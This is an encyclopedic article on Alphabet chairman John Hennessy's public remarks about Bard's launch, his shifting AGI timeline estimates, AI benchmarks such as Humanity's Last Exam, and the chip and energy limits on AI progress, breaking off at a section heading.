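# John Hennessy's public remarks on AI progress, AGI timelines and regulation

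## Hennessy's career, his role at Alphabet and the launch of Bard

John L. Hennessy (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, a former president of Stanford University and the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since early 2023 he has commented publicly on how capable AI systems are, when they might match human beings and how governments should regulate them. He helped invent the type of processor used in almost every new computer, so he speaks with authority on what machines can compute and at what cost. Because Alphabet sells AI, he also has an interest in how people judge it.

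### Career

Hennessy joined the Stanford faculty in 1977 and in 1981 began the MIPS project to build RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processors. A RISC processor has a small set of simple instructions that it can carry out very fast. Software combines these instructions to perform complicated operations, and the whole program usually finishes sooner than it would on a chip with more complex instructions built in. In 1984 Hennessy co-founded a company to sell the design. He and David Patterson, who had led similar work at Berkeley, wrote textbooks on computer architecture that universities still use, and they shared the 2017 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

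Hennessy's expertise is in hardware, and he is one of the people who helped develop modern computer chips. He did not make his name in machine learning, and his opinions about what AI models will be able to do are those of a well-placed observer.

Hennessy was president of Stanford from September 2000 to August 2016. Google had started there as a research project by two doctoral students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. He joined the company's board in 2004, became lead independent director in 2007 and has chaired the Alphabet board since January 2018, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Shareholders re-elected him as a director in June 2026 with about 85% support, the lowest of the ten nominees.

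### What the chair decides, and what he owns

The post is non-executive, so Hennessy has no management job at the company. He sets the board's agendas, leads the independent directors' separate sessions, and heads the committee that vets new directors and oversees succession planning. The board supervises strategy and risk, while Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and his managers run the business and decide whether to release a chatbot. "The management team really leads the company," Hennessy told a student interviewer in The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*, an undated conversation that probably took place in late 2025. He said that he helps and hopes to provide useful input. So when he explains why Google did something, he is usually describing other people's decision.

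He also does not control the shareholders' votes. Page and Brin own most of a class of stock that carries ten votes a share, and Alphabet puts their combined voting power at 52.7%.

Hennessy has a financial interest in Alphabet. In April 2026 a trust of which he is a trustee held 20,624 of the company's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The trust also owns non-voting Class C shares. It sold some of these at a little over $300 each and kept more than 5,000, according to a March 2026 insider filing reproduced by PortfolioSavvy (2026). At a similar price the Class A shares would be worth about $6 million. Alphabet paid him $617,529 for his work on the board in 2025, most of it in stock. The company classes him as independent under stock-exchange rules, but this does not guarantee that he is indifferent to the share price. Alphabet requires its outside directors to hold at least $1 million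 of its stock to align their interests with those of other shareholders.

In 2026 Alphabet's board, which Hennessy chairs, asked shareholders to reject one proposal on board oversight of AI and another for a report on AI-generated misinformation, arguing that existing committees and policies already covered both. The proposals won about 4% and 9% of the vote, respectively. Hennessy signed the notice containing the recommendations, but they were the board's collective position and don't reliably show what any one director thinks.

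### ChatGPT and the announcement of Bard

Bard, Google's first public chatbot, ran on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. During training, computers use data to set the model's internal numbers. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. No chatbot of 2023 came near artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

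LLMs can produce false but convincing text, which engineers call hallucination, and this matters for the whole Bard episode. It happens because an LLM produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, and a false sentence can be just as likely and fluent as a true one.

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017 and described a chatbot named Meena in early 2020. The Meena team wanted a limited public release, but Google's leaders refused because they said the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles, according to a Wall Street Journal history summarised by 9to5Google (2023). After OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Google employees began to ask whether they had missed their chance. At a staff meeting that December, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, answered that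 the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move "more conservatively", CNBC reported in an article reposted by Newsio (2022). Pichai and Dean also told staff at the meeting that Google's models were as powerful as OpenAI's, according to The Decoder.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and began testing it (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up*). In a promotional video, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Conversation pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% and the company lost $100 billion in market value, Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They attributed the fall to the error and to a company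 event that failed to impress, which both added to concern that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

### Hennessy at TechSurge

Five days later, on 13 February, Hennessy spoke at the TechSurge summit, which the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The record of his remarks consists of two news reports and a short transcript that the host published that May, and these accounts only partly match.

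In a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2023), Hennessy said of Bard that Google had been "hesitant to productize this" because it did not think the system was ready to be a product, although "as a demonstration vehicle, it's a great piece of technology". He said a company does not want to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things", and that the whole industry was struggling to build products that were sensitive to correctness and toxicity. He would not comment on the public's reaction to Bard.

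The host's transcript, published by DeWitt (2023) in *Tech Trend Outlook*, contains a sharper version of the first reason. Hennessy said he was impressed by ChatGPT's command of language and by how much it got right, at least superficially, but he also remarked on its unfailing confidence. "They can't tell whether they actually have the right answer," he said of such systems. This is a more serious criticism than inaccuracy, because a system that states everything with equal confidence gives its user no hint about which answers to check. A reference book with a known error rate is still usable. In the same transcript, Hennessy called chat applications in general partly "just a demo", so he did not apply the phrase only to Google's late entry.

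His forecast survives only in paraphrase, and the two reporters heard different things. CNBC had him saying that generative AI was one to two years from being a truly useful tool for the broader public. In SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023) the same one or two years applied to useful business intelligence applications, with mainstream use not yet ready without more guardrails. The second version is the more cautious one, since it commits him to a date for business customers and to none for everybody else. No direct quotation settles which he meant. (He also brought forward his estimate for AGI that day.)

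Hennessy suggested that developers might address the problem by training models on a selected part of the web instead of all of it, and by building systems for particular tasks instead of one that does everything. Until then, he said, people could treat the output as a draft to improve. He often called the technology an "amplifier" of human ability.

### A company's excuse or a real defect

SiliconANGLE's reporter raised the suspicion that a Google chairman has every reason to cast doubt on a rival's product. The timing strengthens that suspicion, because Alphabet had just been publicly embarrassed and it was more comfortable to say the company had been careful than to admit it was late. Google also had commercial motives for holding back. According to Search Engine Land, its executives feared for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion, because a chatbot that answers questions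 directly might leave less room for paid links. Hennessy did not mention advertising in his published remarks from the summit.

But the concern about wrong and toxic answers predated Bard's embarrassing launch. Google's leaders had blocked Meena on similar grounds before ChatGPT existed, and Dean had warned of the risk to Google's reputation two months before Bard's launch. Perhaps the strongest support for the concern comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, because he had an interest in playing it down. In December 2022 he wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now", a comment that Newsio also carried.

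Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's underlying technology and Google's chief internet evangelist, spoke at the same summit and was much harsher than Hennessy. ChatGPT had got his biography wrong, and he compared it to a "salad shooter", a kitchen gadget that slices and tosses vegetables, because it mixes facts together without detecting the errors. When somebody asked him for a better application than writing fiction, he answered "snake oil". Cerf worked for Google and his example came from a competitor's product, so his agreement with Hennessy is hardly independent. His technical explanation doesn't depend on his impartiality, though, and it applied equally to Bard.

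Hennessy's description of Bard as a demonstration was also accurate. At a staff meeting on 2 March, Pichai said, "We haven't launched the product yet," and explained that Google had published the February announcement because news might leak once outside testers had access. His remarks were reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), a CNBC article that later became an exhibit in a US government case against Google. One employee described the defect in a question at the meeting, saying that Bard and ChatGPT were language models, "not knowledge models".

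The defect doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI's model had the same fault, and OpenAI released it with a warning. Google opened Bard to the public later in March 2023 with the fault still there. Asked about hallucinations that April, Pichai told the television interviewer Scott Pelley that nobody in the field had solved the problem (quoted in Murray, 2023). Google had meanwhile lowered its standard for the second of Hennessy's two worries. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored products on their readiness for release. Its AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told colleagues that a score of "80, 85 percent" might be enough on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. Readiness was therefore partly a threshold that managers could change, and they lowered it because of competition.

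Brin later said at Stanford, in December 2025, that Google had "messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper, and that it had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). Hennessy had given the second reason in milder words. His account of the hesitation was accurate, but it left out the underinvestment, an omission that suited Alphabet and that a chairman might prefer in the week after a $100 billion loss.

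### From Bard to Gemini 4

In February 2024 Google renamed Bard as Gemini, after the family of models behind it. That month its image generator produced offensive pictures that misrepresented the race of people in historical settings. Brin said in Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (2024) that Google had "definitely messed up". Google recovered with later models. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin was back at work programming on Gemini and that Page was involved in strategy. In his letter to shareholders that April, Hennessy called Gemini 3 "state-of-the-art".

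On 5 August 2026 Google announced new leadership for its AI work in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet and chair of Google DeepMind, a different post from Hennessy's as chair of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini. Dean, who had defended Google's caution in 2022, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran engineer, to start a company for machine learning and scientific discovery with Google's support, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). The Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users by then, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). The first Gemini 4 models followed in the autumn.

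Judging by the number of users, the public stopped waiting some time ago for AI models to meet Hennessy's conditions, but this doesn't show whether the models now meet them. When Gemini 3 arrived in November 2025, Pichai was still telling people not to "blindly trust everything" the models say (quoted in Tubefilter, 2025).

Brin told his Stanford audience a month later that AI systems were still "periodically dumb enough" for people to supervise them anyway. Hennessy made a similar point about programming to The Stanford Review, saying it would be careless to assume that AI-written code is always flawless. Both men leave the checking to a person. Hennessy had suggested the same approach to chatbots in 2023, when he described their output as a draft to improve.

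## When he expects artificial general intelligence

At the TechSurge summit in February 2023, Hennessy said that AGI was closer than people in his field had thought. By January 2026 he had shortened his estimate from several decades to between five and ten years. Four of his estimates are on record, two in his own words and two paraphrased by others.

### Four estimates in three years

In the transcript that DeWitt published, Hennessy said "some of us" had thought AGI was "40 or 50 years away", and that "everybody's horizon has moved in by probably 10 or 20 years". Subtracting 20 years from 40 and 10 from 50 gives a range of 20 to 40 years, or 2043 to 2063. The headline of PC Gamer's *Experts say the AI singularity could be here* gave only the near end of that range, "the next two decades".

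Later in 2023 Hennessy spoke at an event held by TDK Ventures, the investment arm of a Japanese electronics company. The firm's president asked him when the singularity would come. TDK Ventures' *Next-Level Computing Will Overcome Energy Limits* paraphrases his answer. He had cut "his original 20- to 40-year estimate in half", which makes 10 to 20 years, and he expected the singularity to take "only a decade". He knew of others who thought five years possible.

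The two accounts from 2023 give different starting points, 40 to 50 years in one and 20 to 40 in the other, but they may not conflict. Taking the cut he described in February off the 40-to-50-year range leaves exactly 20 to 40 years, so his "original" estimate may have been his reduced estimate from February, which he then halved within months. Alternatively, 20 to 40 years may always have been his own estimate, and in February he may have been describing his colleagues' opinion.

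On 27 September 2025, he gave a keynote speech at the NEX-T Summit, a technology conference. Sun (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s Secret to Innovation is Transfer of People*, reported his view that AGI might arrive in less than ten years, again without quoting him on the date. Hennessy's latest estimate is in his own slides for a January 2026 talk, *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026). One slide is headed "The future: artificial general intelligence?" and has the line "When? 5-10 years?" below the heading.

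| Date | Estimate | Form of the record | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 40 or 50 years, less 10 or 20 | His own words | About 2043–2063 |
| Later in 2023 | 20 to 40 years, halved; "only a decade" | Organiser's paraphrase | About 2033–2043 |
| September 2025 | Less than ten years | Reporter's paraphrase | Before late 2035 |
| January 2026 | "5-10 years?" | His own slide | About 2031–2036 |

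Hennessy's forecast changed mostly in 2023. If "only a decade" fairly reports what he said that year, he already expected AGI around 2033. That is close to the middle of the window he gave in 2026, even though the models had improved enormously in between.

### What would count as AGI

Hennessy has used several thresholds for human-level AI, and the choice among them can move the date by decades.

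The lowest standard for AGI is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. At the TDK Ventures event, Hennessy said that LLMs had already passed the test when the judges were not experts. If fooling non-experts were enough, AGI would have arrived by 2023, but he didn't claim that it had. His estimate of a decade was for computer intelligence that even experts across multiple disciplines could not distinguish from a human's.

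For the January 2026 slides he chose "Broad Reasoning at Human-Expert Level". This standard is more practical because the machine no longer has to pass for a person. A system might reason as well as a good chemist, lawyer and historian but still be recognizable as a machine because it answers in two seconds. Passing for an expert requires both expert reasoning and imitating a person, so a machine should reach the 2026 standard no later than the 2023 one.

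The singularity is a higher threshold than AGI because it requires machines to surpass humans, not just match them. At TechSurge, according to PC Gamer, Hennessy described it as the point "where computers really are more capable than humans". SiliconANGLE applied his estimate of 40 to 50 years that day to the singularity, but in the transcript he applied it to AGI. Some of the apparent shortening of his timeline since then may therefore come from comparing a forecast for the singularity with more recent forecasts for AGI. The AGI forecasts should be earlier even if his views have not changed.

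Other people in the industry now use "singularity" for something that has already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In that article, the word means the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. People still chose the research goals and validated the results, so the singularity in Altman's sense can have begun even if the one Hennessy described in 2023 has not.

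Hennessy has sometimes judged models' abilities generously. At the TDK Ventures event he said that Bard could explain mathematics like a graduate-level researcher, at "probably the 98th percentile of human cognition on the subject". Explaining known mathematics is much easier than discovering new mathematics, and earlier that year he had complained that chatbots can't tell when they are wrong. In September 2025 he called gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad "PhD-level math". The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems, though very hard, require ingenuity more than the specialised knowledge needed for a doctorate.

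### Why he brought the date forward

In February 2023, Hennessy was impressed by ChatGPT's command of language and by what larger models could do. With each jump in size, he said, "we seem to be able to do new tasks." Developers did not have to invent a separate method for each one. If size alone keeps producing new abilities, reaching AGI is largely a matter of money and engineering, and an observer can forecast progress by extrapolating from past gains. But Hennessy added that nobody yet knew where the gains would level off.

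His other reason was the speed of progress. He said at TechSurge that in decades as a computer scientist he had never seen a technology move as fast as neural networks were moving then. He repeated the judgment at the NEX-T Summit, and he told The Stanford Review, "AI is moving faster than any technology has ever moved in my lifetime." He included the microprocessor, the personal computer and the internet in the comparison. He worked through all of them, so his judgment is worth something, but a forecast also depends on how far AI still has to go. In *The role of leaders in shaping AI’s transformative impact*, a new-year essay probably from early 2025, he wrote that AI was "still in its early stages" despite its rapid acceleration.

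### Why he still puts it years away

By 2026 Hennessy had become more doubtful that larger models would be enough, writing on one of the January slides, "Simply scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI." He still expected models and their training data to keep growing quickly, but he thought the field also needed new algorithms, kinds of model and chip architectures. He asked whether there might be a better basis for general intelligence than the deep neural network, the many-layered design behind all current LLMs. He had been moving toward this view since 2023, when he asked at the TDK Ventures event whether a smaller model with better training data could beat a big one.

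It is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong about scaling, because developers have done more than make the models of 2023 bigger. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, and they let models reason at length before answering. Hennessy noted the growing importance of reinforcement learning on the same slide as his estimate. Someone who agrees with him that size is not enough could still expect AGI soon, if the missing methods are arriving as fast as the larger models.

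His main objection is that AI does not yet learn as effectively as the human brain. "Babies learn how to speak. They learn how to walk," he told the NEX-T audience. His slides gave the example of chess, which a top human player takes years and perhaps 10,000 games to learn, while a computer takes hours or days and millions of games. The computer needs at least a hundred times as many games but learns faster because it plays so quickly.

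The example partly weakens his argument. Inefficient learning is not much of a handicap where practice is easy to get and a computer can mark the result, as in chess, much of programming, and mathematics when software can check the proofs. It matters far more where experience is slow or expensive to collect, as it is for a robot learning to climb stairs or a manager learning to handle mergers. Hennessy's argument is therefore a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress everywhere.

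He made his most sceptical remark in the interview with The Stanford Review, when asked whether students should still major in computer science. He said the field was still "a long way" from an AGI system that could match human experts on "really hard problems".

The interview is undated, but it probably took place in the last weeks of 2025. It must have followed Google's deal to supply its AI chips to Anthropic, which the companies announced in October 2025, because the interviewer called the deal "recent". Hennessy also mentioned the cancellation of Natcast, a semiconductor research body that lost its federal funding in August 2025, and described the 2017 transformer paper as eight or nine years old.

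The remark fits his slides, although "a long way" sounds much further off than the five to ten years in the January talk, which was very close in date. On the slides he wrote "We still have a ways to go!" beside his definition of AGI, in the same talk in which he suggested that it might be five years away. He seems to have been describing how much the machines still had to learn, and he expected them to learn it fast. The answer was also consistent with his forecast as career advice, because a student who entered university in the autumn of 2025 would normally graduate in 2029, before his window opens.

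### Humanity's Last Exam

Hennessy used Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, to show how far AI had to go. The best score on its leaderboard was under 40%, which he graded an F.

Subject specialists from many universities wrote the questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects and have short answers that a computer can mark. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI organised the work because leading models had reached about 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that Hennessy also mentioned on his slides. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) report that they tried each candidate question on the best models of the day and discarded those the models could answer. This guaranteed low scores at the start. The scores showed only that specialists could still find questions the models couldn't answer, not that the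 models were poor at expert questions in general.

The score soon passed 40%. In February 2026 Google reported 48.4% for an improved version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on reasoning, and in April Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Both results, achieved without tools such as web search, are still an F on the usual American grading scale.

But the grade is misleading, because no human being would pass either. Another of Hennessy's slides charts AI's progress on several benchmarks, with 100% representing human level. A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam, however, would take the combined knowledge of hundreds of specialists, and a brilliant classicist might get almost nothing right outside classics. If AGI means reasoning as well as one expert in each field, the fair comparison is with chemists on the chemistry questions and historians on the history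 questions, which a single percentage for the whole test can't provide.

A high score would not show that a system is AGI either, as Phan and colleagues warn. Each question has one correct answer that somebody already knows, but much expert work is deciding which question to ask, or keeping a project going for months while its aims change.

AI's results in mathematics during 2026 are better evidence, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. By August OpenAI had briefed officials in Washington on Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Axios reported. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just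 solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). About a year earlier, Hennessy had said that AI was a long way from expert level on really hard problems, which is no longer true in mathematics.

He was talking about a general system, though, and mathematics is the subject in which a computer can most easily check its own practice. The evaluation organisation METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary professional work, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to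 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If that rate held until January 2031, the earliest date in Hennessy's window, the horizon would double roughly fourteen times and reach about 200 years of one person's full-time work. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows that his window requires either the trend to slow a great deal or AI to become superb at software and mathematics while remaining below expert level in other fields for years. His argument about learning gives some support for the second possibility. An estimate of ten years now needs much more support than it did when he made it.

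### The comparison with Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, has consistently expected AGI sooner than Hennessy. In May 2023, when Hennessy's published estimate was still 20 to 40 years, Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", Fortune (2023) reported. Two years later he and Sergey Brin both put AGI at around 2030, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). heise online's undated *Google DeepMind CEO* covers an interview in which he was less definite, giving five to ten years at the earliest, the same range as on Hennessy's slide.

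Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate during 2026. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that in May he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 possible, because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He spoke of three to five years in June and two to three by October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) traces the October figure, which means late 2028 to late 2029, to an interview with The Wall Street Journal. Even the end of that range is more than a year before the start of Hennessy's.

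A lower standard of AGI does not explain the difference. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he wants it to produce original ideas. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knows only the physics available before Einstein could arrive at relativity by itself. That is at least as demanding as reasoning at expert level. Hennessy, by contrast, told The Stanford Review that hypotheses could remain "primarily the domain of humans" while AI speeds up the work of exploring them.

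Timing explains more of the gap between Hennessy's and Hassabis's estimates. Hennessy made his in January 2026, when the two estimates were only a few years apart, and Hassabis has revised his at least twice since. Hassabis also sees unreleased systems and works with the people who build them, which should give his estimate more weight. However, a near date helps a laboratory attract money and staff, and Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen some of his language, such as "foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously. Hennessy also has a financial interest in Alphabet, but he gave the later date.

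When The Stanford Review asked whether his contact with Google DeepMind had informed his views, Hennessy talked about the speed of progress and did not say whether it had. He probably recorded a podcast interview, TBCY's *John L. Hennessy, Chairman of Alphabet Inc*, after the January talk, because its show notes mention OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. The notes list AI's rapid progress among the topics but give no date for AGI.

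## What he says limits progress: chips, energy and cost

Stanford published the slides for Hennessy's January 2026 talk, and most of them are about chips and the power they consume. The argument in the slides goes back to the Turing Award lecture that he and David Patterson gave in June 2018. The published version, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019), explained why ordinary processors had almost stopped getting faster and argued for chips that specialise in particular kinds of work.

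### Why ordinary processors stopped improving quickly

From 1986 to about 2002, the performance of general-purpose processors, which can run any program, rose by about 50% a year. By the late 2010s it was rising by about 3% a year, and at that rate a doubling takes 20 years or more.

This is partly because Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, began to slow around 2000. By 2018, chips had one-fifteenth of the transistors they would have had at the old rate.

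The end of Dennard scaling slowed progress more. Robert Dennard had projected that each transistor would use less power as it shrank, so a square millimetre of silicon would need about the same power however many transistors it held. This began to fail in about 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. Since then, packing in more transistors has produced more heat, and a processor that can't shed the heat has to slow down or switch off some of its parts.

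Designers had meanwhile come to rely on speculation, a technique Hennessy called "kind of played out" at the TDK Ventures event in 2023. A modern processor works on dozens of instructions at once, in stages, like an assembly line. About a quarter of the instructions are branches, where the next step depends on a result the processor may not have yet. In speculation, the processor predicts the result and carries on, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. A processor with 60 instructions in progress has predicted about 15 branches in a row. To waste no more than 10% of its work, it must predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993 to the power of 15 is about 0.9. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. On one Intel chip, an average of 19% of instructions were wasted, and undoing the mistakes used more energy.

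Manufacturers also put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This works well only if a program can divide its work among them. Hennessy and Patterson calculated that if 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, 64 cores finish it only about 35 times as fast as one core, although all 64 draw power.

### How specialised chips save energy

A domain-specific architecture is a processor designed for one class of problems. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use since 2015, runs neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. The chip repeats the same operations in a predictable order, so it needs hardly any of the circuitry that general-purpose processors use to guess which instructions come next.

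One instruction can run thousands of multipliers in lockstep, which is more efficient than managing a separate stream of instructions for each. Neural networks also work with rounded numbers, often needing only 8 or 16 bits per number where ordinary processors use 32 or 64. Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and less space to store. Finally, programmers can schedule memory accesses in advance. An ordinary processor depends on caches, small stores of recently used data, which work badly when a program streams through a huge amount of data and rarely reuses any of it.

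Trips to memory matter so much because they use far more energy than arithmetic, according to the figures on Hennessy's slides. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or roughly 43,000 to 87,000 times as much. Even the control work for a single instruction takes 20 to 40 picojoules. In an earlier set of slides, *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, Hennessy (2019) says that an ordinary processor doing a 32-bit multiplication spends only 8% of the energy on multiplying and 60% on control.

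The TPU avoids most of this overhead with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Google chip designer Jouppi (2025) says in the presentation *Architectures for the AI Era* that the chip can use each number it fetches more than 100 times. Hennessy and Patterson reported that, across six common Google workloads, the first TPU was 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient.

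Hennessy's energy figures are old, however. The same table appears in his 2019 slides, and Jouppi traces the 0.03 picojoules to a 2014 lecture about a much earlier generation of chips. An article from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, describes an update for newer chips in which operations took 2.6 times less energy on average and fetching data from outside memory took 6.3 times less. If addition improved by the average amount, fetching data would still take about 18,000 to 36,000 times as much energy as adding it. The gap is probably narrower than in Hennessy's table, but still large enough to support his point.

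### The end of the easy gains

By January 2026, Hennessy was writing that the first decade of specialised chips was "near its end", with the "easy gains largely harvested". His table of TPUs, Google's specialised chips, shows uneven progress from the second version to the seventh, called Ironwood.

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v7 (2025) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit calculations per second | 46 trillion | 2,300 trillion | 50 times |
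| Memory capacity per chip | 16 GB | 192 GB | 12 times |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 600 GB/s | 7,370 GB/s | 12 times |
| Chips in a pod | 256 | 9,216 | 36 times |

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which Patterson co-wrote, gives bandwidths of 700 and 7,300 gigabytes a second, so the increase is about tenfold.

On either set of figures, the chips' calculating speed has grown faster than the rate at which they can fetch data from memory. By Hennessy's numbers, TPU v2 could do about 77 calculations for every byte it fetched, and v7 can do about 312. Unless software does four times as many calculations on each byte, some of the multipliers sit idle. The problem is worse when an LLM writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word. Serving many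 users with each read can reduce the waste.

Patterson and his co-authors are more optimistic than Hennessy. They reject the idea of an "accelerator wall", the prediction that specialised chips would soon improve mostly through better transistors and little through better design. By their count, a TPU pod now has 3,600 times the computing power it had in 2017. But its rated power consumption is 123 times as high, so its efficiency has improved only about thirtyfold.

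Shorter numbers also account for much of the latest jump in efficiency. Ironwood is nearly six times as efficient as the 2023 training chip on 8-bit calculations, but a little under three times as efficient on 16-bit ones. This is because Ironwood does 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while the 2023 chip did both at the same speed.

A threefold gain in two years is still far better than ordinary processors manage, but designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long. Google's TPU 8t, a training chip announced in April 2026, can use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 6,528 gigabytes a second, about a tenth less than Ironwood's. The companion chip for inference, TPU 8i, has about 18% more bandwidth than Ironwood. Google promises up to twice Ironwood's performance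 per watt from both. It has since announced TPU 8i Max, which has twice the 8i's computing power and bandwidth but uses twice the silicon in the same rack space, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

Hennessy proposes redesigning algorithms, models, chips and manufacturing technology together. He has some hope for stacking chips. By his figures, high-bandwidth memory, which already uses stacking, moves 15 times as much data per channel as ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access. But it doesn't shorten the wait for any one piece of data, and taller stacks are hard to cool and to make reliably.

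### More computing and more power

According to Hennessy's slides, AI's demand for computing is quadrupling each year, about twice the growth rate of chip performance. If chip performance doubles each year while demand quadruples, developers have to supply the other doubling with more chips or longer training runs. After five years, they would need 32 times as much total chip time. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, already describes power as "a binding constraint" on data centres.

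Hennessy also warned that the power and cost of inference "could swamp" those of training by 2026. At Google, inference already took 60% of AI energy use from 2019 to 2021, according to a company figure cited in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries in *Joule*. The commentary also cites an estimate that ChatGPT needed 564 megawatt-hours a day in early 2023. At that rate, answering users would take more energy in three days than the 1,287 megawatt-hours that went into training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. But the balance depends on how heavily people use a model and how often its developer retrains it. For BLOOM, an open model with far fewer users, training took much more energy than inference.

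Using a smaller model can reduce the cost of inference. Hennessy's slides compare a model with 14 billion parameters, the internal values set during training, to one with 32 billion. The smaller model reached 98% of the larger one's accuracy and used only 20% of the energy. If the larger model answered 90% of questions correctly, the smaller would answer about 88% correctly and make nearly a fifth more mistakes. The energy savings may justify those extra mistakes in sorting email but not in giving medical advice.

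He also discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of a large network for each piece of text. They can be as accurate as a large model at the cost of a smaller one, though he notes that the cost falls by less than the number of active parameters does.

### The 20-watt brain

Hennessy uses the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, to show how inefficient computers still are. Sun reported that he said in his September 2025 speech that a data centre consumes "1,000 to 10,000 times that amount of power". He repeated the comparison on a slide in January.

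This comes to 20 to 200 kilowatts, which is far too low for a data centre that trains or runs leading models. By de Vries's figures, a single Nvidia AI server drew 6.5 to 10.2 kilowatts in 2023, so Hennessy's data centre could power between 2 and 31 of them. The claim is even harder to reconcile with his own TPU table, because if one pod of 9,216 chips ran on 200 kilowatts, each chip would get about 22 watts, hardly more than a brain uses. Sun also paraphrases him as saying in the same speech that a single AI model can require megawatts, and one megawatt would power 50,000 brains.

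He therefore understated the difference in total power. But a data centre serves many people at once, so it would be fairer to compare how much energy it and a brain use for the same task.

### Ten times the cost of a search

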